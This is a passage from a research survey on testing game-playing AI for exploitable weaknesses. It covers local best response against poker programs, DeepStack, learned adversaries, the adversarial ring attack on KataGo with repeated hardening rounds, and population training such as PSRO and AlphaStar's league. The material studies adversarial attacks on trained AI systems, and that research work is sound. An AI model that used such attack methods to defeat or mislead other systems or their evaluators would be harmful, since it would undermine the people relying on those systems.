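The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 mb/h of each other in all their matches. Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third, Slumbot and Act1, along with older programs from the University of Alberta called Hyperborean. They also tested Full Cards, a large program that tells every hand apart but whose strategy covers only four actions: fold, call, a bet the size of the pot, and all-in (betting every remaining chip). The table shows how much local best response won from each program, in mb/h, for different sets of allowed bets. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, it checked or called in the first two.

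| Bets allowed | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only fold or call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized and all-in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 sizes, all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Slumbot and Act1 can each lose more than 3,000 mb/h, over four times what they would lose by folding every hand. Their close matches did not reveal this, because all the leading programs used the same general method and would not exploit weaknesses that they shared or were not built to look for.

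These programs simplify both the cards and the bets. A program that includes only bets of 10,000 and 15,000 chips has to treat a bet of 12,000 as one of them, or as a mixture, and so miscalculates how many chips it needs to call. Schmid attributes the large losses to this *translation* problem. That explanation fits Full Cards, which has no card groups, but not Hyperborean. Local best response still won 4,789 mb/h against Hyperborean 2014 when it used only bets that the program already included, which needed no translation. Lisý and Bowling conclude that the card groups caused considerably more of the damage than the missing bet sizes.

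### How the measuring adversary can mislead

Local best response is greedy. This weakness is easiest to see against a program that always calls, because the best response to it is known. With 200 big blinds to bet, a best response waits for all the cards and goes all-in on the better half of its hands. It wins three-quarters of those bets and loses a quarter, for an average of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even if more cards are to come, and averages only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds, it averaged 49.

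The same short-sightedness explains why local best response can do worse with more options. Against Hyperborean 2014, it won 721 mb/h when it could only fold or call, but 574 when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes in every round. A true best response could never do worse with more options, because it could ignore the extra ones. But local best response makes large early bets, which cause Hyperborean to fold hands it would otherwise have gone on to misplay.

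Even the ranking of the programs depends on which bet sizes are available in each round. Of the three competition programs in the table, Act1 looks by far the most exploitable with 56 bet sizes in all rounds, but the least exploitable with the same bets in only the last two.

Full Cards is the clearest example of why a program can have a weakness even when local best response loses to it. Using only the program's own bet sizes, local best response lost 536 mb/h. Lisý and Bowling could compute the true best response with those sizes, and it wins 90 mb/h, so the method missed a weakness even within this smaller game. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mb/h. It still won 1,849 mb/h with just the minimum bet, all-in, and two, four and eight times the pot.

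Full Cards had trained in a game with few bet sizes, so a test limited to the same sizes missed its weaknesses against other bets. An evaluator that wasn't used in training can still share the training's restrictions. Lisý and Bowling also tried a softer form of translation that interpolates between known bet sizes, but the program still lost 1,981 mb/h.

### DeepStack

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, tried to remove the source of these weaknesses. Each time their program has to act, it works out a new strategy for the current situation, using its actual cards and the actual pot size, instead of relying on a stored strategy for a simplified game. It looks a limited distance ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each hand is worth beyond that point. It can also respond to a bet of any size without translating it into a familiar one.

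DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professional players and won 492 mb/h. Local best response lost to it by between 383 and 775 mb/h under all four bet menus the researchers tried. These included the 56-size menu with which local best response had beaten Full Cards, and one that concentrated betting on the second round, where DeepStack relies most on the neural network's estimates. The researchers also varied the bets DeepStack could make, and local best response still lost by about 400 mb/h or more on average.

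This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws that ruined the earlier programs, but it is little help in estimating how exploitable DeepStack is. Exploitability can't be below zero, so a lower bound of −383 adds no information. Moravčík and colleagues say that DeepStack may still have flaws, but that the results show finding them would take a more sophisticated search.

A proof could in principle give an upper bound instead. Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of their method is less than

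k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε bounds the error in the network's estimates, T is the number of iterations used to compute each strategy, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. With accurate enough estimates and enough computation, the method would come as close to equilibrium as anyone wanted. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and this shortcut voids the guarantee. The theorem supports the general method, but it gives no number for the program that played the professionals.

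### Training an adversary to find the worst case

Local best response depends on a rule of thumb made for poker. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) replaces that rule with a new adversary trained by reinforcement learning, combined with a search through possible continuations. In games with hidden cards, the adversary uses the program's strategy to infer which cards the program is likely to hold. The approach works in almost any two-player zero-sum game. *OpenHoldem* (2020) describes a similar learned adversary for no-limit poker.

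In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare the adversary's winnings with the exact maximum an opponent could win. The adversary, which used a neural network, won 94% to 97% of that maximum in Liar's Dice and 86% to 93% in Leduc hold'em. One tested program had trained on 100,000 hands of Leduc with a standard reinforcement-learning method that does not tend to produce safe strategies. It was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. A near-equilibrium program beat it head to head but won only about 30% of what a best response would have won, so judging it by that match would greatly underestimate its exploitability.

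The learned adversary and local best response did poorly against different strategies. In hold'em, local best response found 99% of the available winnings against a program that always calls, while the learned adversary found 69%. Local best response did well there because it assumes that everyone calls to the end. Against random play, the learned adversary found 99% and local best response found 65%, because beating a random player takes more than one step of planning. Researchers can always run both and keep the larger result, because each gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss.

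A learned adversary can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play, and saved copies of it along the way. In chess, their adversary learned to beat the copy from 50,000 training steps but found no way to beat copies from 100,000 steps or later. The program was still far from perfect, since even with its full search it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the adversary never won early on and so had no successes to learn from. In Go, their adversary succeeded by steering the program into final positions that the program misjudged.

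They suggest recording the effort needed to find an exploit as well as its size, which would help distinguish programs that have the same exploitability but very different skill. In Go, for example, the adversary needed much longer to find an exploit when the program searched more before each move. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports a related pattern for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In a three-player version, a learned adversary earned about 1.0 units a round against a copy of Solly with 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against much later copies. Some of that drop could be due to weaknesses that became too subtle for the adversary to find rather than disappearing.

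All this takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 specialised processors for a day. In Leduc, the learned adversary took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation does in 30 millionths of a second. Timbers and colleagues see no strong reason to use a learned adversary where the exact calculation is feasible.

### What a lower bound can certify

The newest results have the same limits. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, trained a no-limit program by self-play for four days, letting it choose bets of any size. Over 900,000 hands against a current version of Slumbot, it won 13.5 mb/h with a margin of error of 36.7, which is effectively a tie. Local best response lost 1,623 mb/h to the new program, although it had won thousands from the 2016 Slumbot. The new program clearly avoids some weaknesses that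 local best response is good at finding, but it might have others that a different adversary would find.

Kubíček and colleagues also used a learned adversary to estimate exploitability in a version of Blotto, a game about dividing resources between battlefields. Some estimates were negative, which means the adversary had failed to find a strategy that at least breaks even.

A large lower bound, such as the 3,302 mb/h for Act1, is enough to reject a program, and no later test can overturn it. A small lower bound can't show that a program is safe, and comparing two lower bounds can't show which program is safer, because the program with the lower figure may just be harder for this adversary to attack. Both judgments require an upper bound, from an exact calculation or from a proof that covers the program as it actually plays.

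Researchers rarely have a worst-case measurement for full-sized games. *BluffJAX* (2026), a recent collection of poker and other bluffing games for testing learning algorithms, reports exploitability for Kuhn and Leduc poker. For two-player Texas hold'em, it reports only how the programs perform against one previously trained opponent.

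## Go programs hardened against a known attack

Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so researchers can't compute an exact best response to a Go program. They can only train an adversary and measure how often it wins. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). KataGo's developer then trained it to resist the attack, and the researchers attacked it again. Several rounds of this have produced a detailed record of what happens when developers harden a very strong program against a known weakness.

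### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, and the search explores possible continuations, adding one position at each step. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional and that KataGo is better than any human once it searches more than about 128 steps per move. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself.

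The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. Unlike a self-play program, it learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network for both sides. The researchers let it query KataGo's network but not read the weights. A random player would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so the adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

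A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost every game. The rule also created a small weakness, because in some standoffs the player who moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass.

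A second adversary, trained against the program with this rule, exploited a much more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

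This adversary ranked at about novice level in over 2,300 games on a public server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Amateurs therefore beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger.

The attack also worked on programs that the adversary had never played. It won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage.

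### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the stones never move. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The adversary begins by placing a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary walls in the ring from outside, and it can then capture the whole ring by filling the last empty points beside it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, a move that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

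The closed shape itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions containing a ring and changed one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. This made almost no difference to who was really winning, but it dramatically changed the evaluations by many versions of KataGo.

Searching further ahead helps only if the search reaches the capture. Of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move after searching 1,600 steps, it found a winning move in eight after searching 500,000. But the adversary had also trained against deeper search, and it learned to set its traps earlier. The capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while searching a million steps, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

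### Adding examples of the attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions with the ring attack under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a KataGo searching only 32 steps. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the patched networks, and it won 47% of games against a KataGo searching 4,096 steps.

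In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which never lost to the original adversary. They tuned the adversary further, which raised its win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computing as the defence. They do not state the search depth for the 92%, but their detailed results show the tuned adversary winning 65% of games at 4,096 steps and 27% at 65,536. Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training as well, and by May 2024 the same adversary won only 3% at 4,096 steps. The researchers then tuned another adversary, which won 75%, and 56% at 65,536 steps.

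The table shows the three rounds. All "after tuning" results are at 4,096 steps, and one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for one day.

| KataGo network | Known adversary | After tuning | Cost of tuning, GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 293 |

If the researchers had tested each network only against the known adversary, they would have concluded that the defence worked. The falling compute in the last column does not show that KataGo became easier to attack, because the last two runs both started from the adversary tuned for May 2023. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the 1,098-day run was slow because of its training schedule and because it happened to find a ring shape that was hard to improve.

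All three tuned adversaries still attack rings, but the shapes differ. One almost always builds the same pattern inside the ring, and another makes the ring large and oblong. A person who knows how to escape one of these attacks can escape the others, but KataGo had to learn each variant separately.

To look for a different kind of weakness, Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early copy of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings. It learned what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's doomed groups then survives. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps, but was much less effective at greater depth. After Wu added examples of it to KataGo's training, it won none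 of 200 games.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu chose KataGo's training positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues tested whether an automatic process could keep finding and repairing weaknesses until none remained. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, which preserved its ordinary skill. The adversary then trained against the updated KataGo.

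The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, far less than the 5,114 for the nine rounds of attack. When searching 256 steps, each new version of the program soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with. In the cross-table of all versions and adversaries, the final program beat every earlier adversary as long as it searched at least 16 steps. A held-out adversary, the one tuned against KataGo's December 2023 network, won only 5% of its games against the final program.

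The researchers then trained three adversaries to attack the final program. The first was the ninth in the existing series. The other two were new and had no access to the intermediate versions of the program. One of these started from the same early copy that had led to the gift attack, and the other started from the finished original adversary.

| Adversary | 512 steps | 4,096 steps | 65,536 steps | Training cost, share of the program's |
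|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh, from the early copy | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Fresh, from the original adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

Both fresh adversaries found new versions of the ring attack. They searched 600 steps per move, slightly more than the program's 512, but they still won more than half their games with only 64 steps, so the extra search doesn't explain their success.

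The hardening helped. At 4,096 steps, the 2022 KataGo lost 97% of its games to the original adversary, while the hardened program loses only about one in twenty to the two fresh adversaries, whose training had levelled off. This is only weak evidence that the program is safe at this depth, because the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 steps, so the program still has a serious weakness at that depth.

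Hardening also weakened the program in ordinary play. At 4,096 steps, the unhardened 2022 KataGo beats the hardened program in about two games out of three, although both are far stronger than any human.

### The cost of an attack as a measure

Timbers and colleagues had suggested recording how much effort an exploit takes to find, as well as its size. Tseng and colleagues define a measure of robustness based on this effort. For a fixed amount of search by the program, they measure the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats it in a given share of games without searching more than the program does. They divide this by the computation used to train the program. For an adversary that wins half the time, the ratio can't exceed 1, because anyone could repeat the program's training and get an equal opponent.

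As with exploitability, attacks can show that a program is easy to beat but not that it is hard to beat.

The ratio also depends on how much of the defender's compute is counted. The first fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the 28,296 used to produce the hardened program. But 21,681 of those 28,296 GPU-days went into KataGo's ordinary training, before the hardening began. The hardening itself, including all the adversaries it used, took about 6,600 GPU-days, and the fresh adversary took about a fifth of that. The attacker still has the advantage, but it is smaller than when KataGo's ordinary training is included.

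The benefit of hardening depends on search depth. At 256 steps of search, the fresh adversary was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days. This was less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the unhardened KataGo, so nine rounds of defence had not increased the compute needed for a shallow-search attack. At 4,096 steps, the fresh adversary was winning only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary was winning about 94% after 1,206 GPU-days against KataGo with only the passing rule added.

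### Is the network to blame?

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings. To test this, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

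The original adversary, without further training, beat the new program in 2.5% of games at 512 steps. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 steps. Tseng and colleagues also built a position on a small 11×11 board, where information has less distance to travel. Black is winning in this position, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause, although they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would handle such positions correctly.

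The choice of network may still affect how often an attack succeeds. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This hybrid cut an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. KataGo's patched networks did even better against adversaries they had trained to resist, but then lost to tuned ones, so a test of the hybrid's robustness would need an adversary trained specifically against it.

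### Is self-play to blame?

Since convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely explanation. Self-play gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions, because its opponent has the same strength and habits. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, misjudging one does not lose games, so training never corrects the mistake. Idealized forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium that no adversary could exploit, but KataGo's training evidently has not.

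There is some direct evidence that self-play leaves gaps of this kind. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger until Wu added positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer program without those positions, and it lost one of its three games against professionals after misplaying the same opening. The ring weakness also appeared early in that program's training and did not shrink as it became stronger.

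But none of these experiments compared self-play with another training method while keeping the network and amount of computation the same. All the programs that lost to ring attacks probably learned in much the same way, and all of them used neural networks. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the vulnerability might come from deep learning more generally.

Their other explanation is that the defences were trained against too few kinds of attack. Each adversary in the nine-round series started from the one before, and all nine attacked rings. Results against the held-out adversary give this explanation some support. Successive versions of the program resisted it better up to the fourth round and then stopped improving, as one would expect if the later rounds added little new. Some of the later adversaries were also weak, because the researchers cut their training short to save computation.

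A lack of variety in the attacks does not fully explain why KataGo learned so little from the ones it saw. It trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones, while a human beginner can learn the general idea from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues list this failure to generalize as a separate problem. They think a large enough collection of attacks might still overcome it, but they could not produce one because each new attack took so long to train. Training against a growing population of opponents tests more directly whether variety helps.

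### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo released a larger design that same month, but Tseng's team did not test it because their software would have needed substantial changes. KataGo's training log lists even stronger networks from March and April 2026. KataGo has also released networks based on transformers, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post from the Go analysis service AI Sensei.

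There appears to be no published test of the 2025 and 2026 networks against ring attacks, old or newly trained. Their published ratings don't show whether they resist such attacks, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and a weakness that all the networks share would not affect the results. Based on the earlier rounds, the known adversaries would probably win few games against the new networks, and an adversary tuned specifically against those networks would win many more.

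## Training against a population of opponents

KataGo's defences may have failed because they were trained against too few kinds of attack. If so, the natural remedy is *population training*, in which a system faces a set of different opponents that usually grows during training. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general method for this in 2017, after measuring how much performance agents lose by learning with a single partner.

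### Partners from other runs

Their clearest evidence comes from a simple game of laser tag. Two agents move around a small map, each seeing only the squares near it, and an agent scores a point when it hits the other twice with a light beam. In each training run, the two agents learned at the same time, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. The researchers repeated the run several times with different random seeds, then paired the first agent from every run with the second agent from every run.

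They recorded the results in a cross-table that they call a *joint policy correlation matrix*. The row shows which run the first agent came from and the column shows which run the second came from. Each cell holds the pair's combined score, averaged over 100 games. Agents that trained together meet on the diagonal. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O is the average off it, the proportional loss from changing partners is

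(D − O)/D.

On the simplest map, agents earned an average reward of 30.44 with the partners they had trained with (D) and 20.03 with new partners (O), a loss of 34.2%. The loss was 62.5% on a second map and 71.7% on a third, where the agents could see less of the game. The new partners had been trained with the same algorithm on the same map, with only a different random seed. In two other tasks, collecting apples and walking to a destination, changing partners reduced the reward by only 0.3% and 2.2%, presumably because those tasks need no coordination.

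The matrix shows that agents can come to depend on one partner's habits even when nobody is trying to exploit them. These losses don't measure exploitability, though. An agent loses no points when it is tagged, so the game isn't zero-sum, and a low combined score means that the pair made fewer tags.

### Growing a set of strategies

Lanctot and colleagues call their remedy *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, where an oracle is any procedure that returns a best response. It starts with one or more strategies and repeats four steps:

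1. Play every strategy in the set against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. Treat the payoff table as a small game, in which choosing a strategy counts as a single move, and find an equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a new strategy against opponents drawn from that mixture, getting as close to a best response as possible.
4. Add the new strategy to the set and start again, unless it gains nothing against the mixture.

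Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the third step because the opponents don't change during it. In rock-paper-scissors, the process takes three rounds if it starts from rock alone.

| Round | Strategies in the set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

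In round 2 the mixture is all paper, because a player choosing between only rock and paper has no reason to choose rock. The set still contains rock, which matters in round 3. A method that replied only to the latest opponent would answer scissors with rock, then rock with paper, and repeat this cycle forever. Each new player would beat its predecessor every time, so the training record would look excellent even though exploitability stayed at 1.

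*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, avoids the cycle by replying to an even mixture of all earlier strategies. After rock and paper, the mixture is half of each. Paper scores 0.5 against this mixture and scissors scores 0, so the next reply is paper again. The runs of repeated moves get longer, but the mixture slowly approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture always converges to an equilibrium.

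*Double oracle* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) is PSRO with an exact equilibrium in the second step and an exact best response in the third. It always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the number of rounds can be exponential in games with hidden information.

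PSRO covers all these methods because its second step can use any rule for choosing the mixture. An equilibrium is not always the best choice because it may give no weight to most strategies in the set, and a new strategy is then not trained against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore used a rule that gives every strategy a minimum probability.

For laser tag they ran a faster, parallel version that trains ten levels of agents at once, each against a mixture of agents at its own level and below. Changing partners then lowered scores by 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% on the three maps. For the second map, the paper reports a loss of 62.5% before and 8.2% after, but its average scores imply 61% and 13%. The improvement is large either way. Most of the improvement came from the first few levels. On the third map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. Scores with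 familiar partners fell by about 7% on the first and third maps.

In Leduc hold'em, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks. PSRO won more from a fixed set of opponents, but fictitious play ended up less exploitable. The researchers suggest this is because PSRO mixes whole strategies while the other method learns an average for each decision, a difference that matters late in a hand.

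### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of population training is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time, seeing only what their own units can see. Many strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a *league* of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

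The league had three kinds of agent. The *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, were meant to become good players. They played 35% of their games against themselves and 50% against past members of the league. The rest were against former opponents they could no longer beat and agents that had exposed their weaknesses. *Main exploiters* trained only to beat the current main agents. *League exploiters* trained against all past members to find strategies that no league member could beat. Vinyals and colleagues froze a copy of an exploiter and added it to the league once it won more than 70% of its games against each of its targets, or when it reached a time limit. They then reset main exploiters to their starting point, a network trained to imitate human players, to find another weakness. They reset league exploiters a quarter of the time.

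When a main agent played past members, it met the hard ones more often. The probability of choosing an opponent was proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. With p = 2, opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would get about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games. Even sampling would let the agent neglect a rare but strong counter-strategy, since an agent that beats 899 opponents out of 900 and always loses to the last one still wins 99.9% of its games. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) describes the difference from PSRO in similar terms: a main agent has to beat everyone in the population, not only the strategies that an equilibrium would use.

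Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller experiment, with one map and one race. The table shows the main agents' Elo rating and a score for the whole league, which compares leagues when each uses its best mixture of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
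| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, a 284-point lead means winning about 84% of games. The researchers treat the last column as a measure of exploitability, but it reflects only weaknesses that some league in the comparison had learned to exploit. A league with exploiters also trains more agents, which could explain part of the gain.

A second comparison shows why ratings alone can mislead. Pure self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, while fictitious play reached only 1,143. But the self-play agent won only 46% of games, on average over training, against whichever of its past versions was hardest for it to beat, compared with 69% for fictitious play. An even split between self-play and hard past opponents did best on both measures, with an Elo of 1,540 and a 71% win rate.

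Human games supplied much of the variety. Without any human data, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 149, a much larger effect than the exploiters had. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, so it is very unlikely to discover a good air strategy by chance. They first trained every agent to imitate human play, then penalized departures from it and sometimes rewarded main agents for following a strategy sampled from human games.

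In anonymous online games, the final AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its opponents didn't know what they were playing and couldn't study it over many games, so the researchers note that these games don't directly measure how it would hold up under repeated play. There were two other signs of robustness: the main agents steadily improved against held-out agents trained to follow particular human strategies, and the main exploiters became less successful over time.

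The decline of the exploiters is weaker evidence than it looks, because exploiters can also fail for lack of training. This happened in *TStarBot-X* (2020), which tried to reproduce the league with much less computation. Training each exploiter as much as AlphaStar's took more than ten days for a single period. With less training, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed weaknesses too, even though it had far more computation, with twelve agents each training for 44 days on 32 specialised processors. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with explicit goals are much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league.

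### Rewarding diversity

Adding a strategy to a population helps only if it contributes something new, so many researchers train each new strategy to maximize its payoff plus a bonus for its distance from the existing ones. Some measure this distance by comparing behavior, meaning the situations a strategy reaches and the actions it takes there. Others compare results, counting two strategies as different if their rows in the cross-table are far apart.

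Neither kind of difference is valuable in itself. Suppose someone adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors that loses to the other three. Its row in the cross-table is unlike any other, so it would score highly on a measure of difference based on results, but no sensible player would use it.

A more relevant measure is *population exploitability*, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the population's strategies can achieve. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the population in round 2 contains rock and paper. Its equilibrium mixture, all paper, has an exploitability of 1. The least exploitable mixture, one-third rock and two-thirds paper, has an exploitability of 1/3, so this is the population exploitability. Adding the useless fourth move would leave it unchanged, while adding scissors lowers it to 0.

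Adding a strategy to a population cannot raise the population's exploitability, because players can always ignore the new strategy. Bighashdel and colleagues report that in 2023 Yao and colleagues found no connection between several popular diversity measures and the quality of the resulting equilibrium. Yao's team instead proposed a bonus that rewards a new strategy for being far from every mixture of the existing ones.

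*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this bonus in Goofspiel, a bidding game played with 13 cards. The experiment used four rules for choosing the opponent mixture, each with and without the bonus, and every version got the same number of game steps. The table shows estimated population exploitability (lower is better) halfway through training and at the end.

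| Rule for the mixture | Halfway, no bonus | Halfway, with bonus | End, no bonus | End, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.284 | 0.335 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Even mixture | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
| AlphaRank, an evolutionary ranking | 0.188 | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Lanctot and colleagues' rule | 0.498 | 0.562 | 0.366 | 0.309 |

Halfway through, the bonus had made the results worse under all four rules. By the end it had helped under three of them, although only the gains for the even mixture and for Lanctot and colleagues' rule clearly exceed the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that favouring diverse additions does not reliably produce a better population. The bonus may help given enough training, but a team with a fixed budget could easily get worse results with it.

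Variety among opponents also doesn't guarantee variety in the situations they create. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched directly for situations that were difficult for a program trained to play a football video game. The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell, it kept the starting positions where the program fell furthest short of a reference player, then altered them to look for worse ones. Covering every cell makes it hard for the search to narrow to one kind of weakness, which is what happened when the Go adversaries settled on the ring.

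### What the equilibrium guarantees

PSRO stops when the trained response gains nothing against the current mixture. Whether the mixture is then safe depends on how good that response was. In a two-player zero-sum game where both players have the same options, let g be the trained response's average gain against the mixture σ, and let ε be the amount by which it falls short of an exact best response. Then

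ex(σ) = g + ε.

Researchers can measure g by playing games. They can also calculate ε in a small game, but not in StarCraft. If g is zero, they know only that the mixture is safe against the strategies already in the population and the new one that training found.

Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors cannot represent scissors. In round 2 the mixture is all paper, and the learner's best reply is paper, which gains nothing. The process stops and reports an equilibrium, but the mixture has an exploitability of 1 because scissors would beat it every time. Neither a longer run nor more opponents from the same learner would help. Nine rounds of attack and defence left KataGo in a similar position, because the attackers kept producing variations on the ring. The same reasoning applies when the opponents are attackers or panels of graders for a language model.

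The guarantee also applies only to the mixture, not to its individual members. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of 0, but each of its three strategies has an exploitability of 1 when played alone. Lanctot and colleagues tested the top-level agent alone in laser tag. On the first two maps, its score fell by 14.7% and 27% when its partner changed, about three times the mixture's drop, though on the third map it did slightly better than the mixture. The AlphaStar agents that played humans were also single main agents, so no equilibrium argument applies to them.

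*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the best-response step matters. The researchers ran the same loop for 20 rounds but had a language model write each new strategy as a short program. In the simplest version, the model wrote the program in one attempt. In another, it revised programs that were losing, and in the strongest, AlphaEvolve evolved and tested many variants. For comparison, the researchers also used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, the usual choice for PSRO.

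They then tested the resulting mixtures on held-out opponents. The rock-paper-scissors opponents were 43 programs, most of which have patterns that an observant player can exploit, and each match lasted 1,000 throws. The three Leduc hold'em opponents were a near-equilibrium program, one that always calls and one that always folds, and each match lasted 100 hands. The table shows average winnings per match and the loss to the worst opponent.

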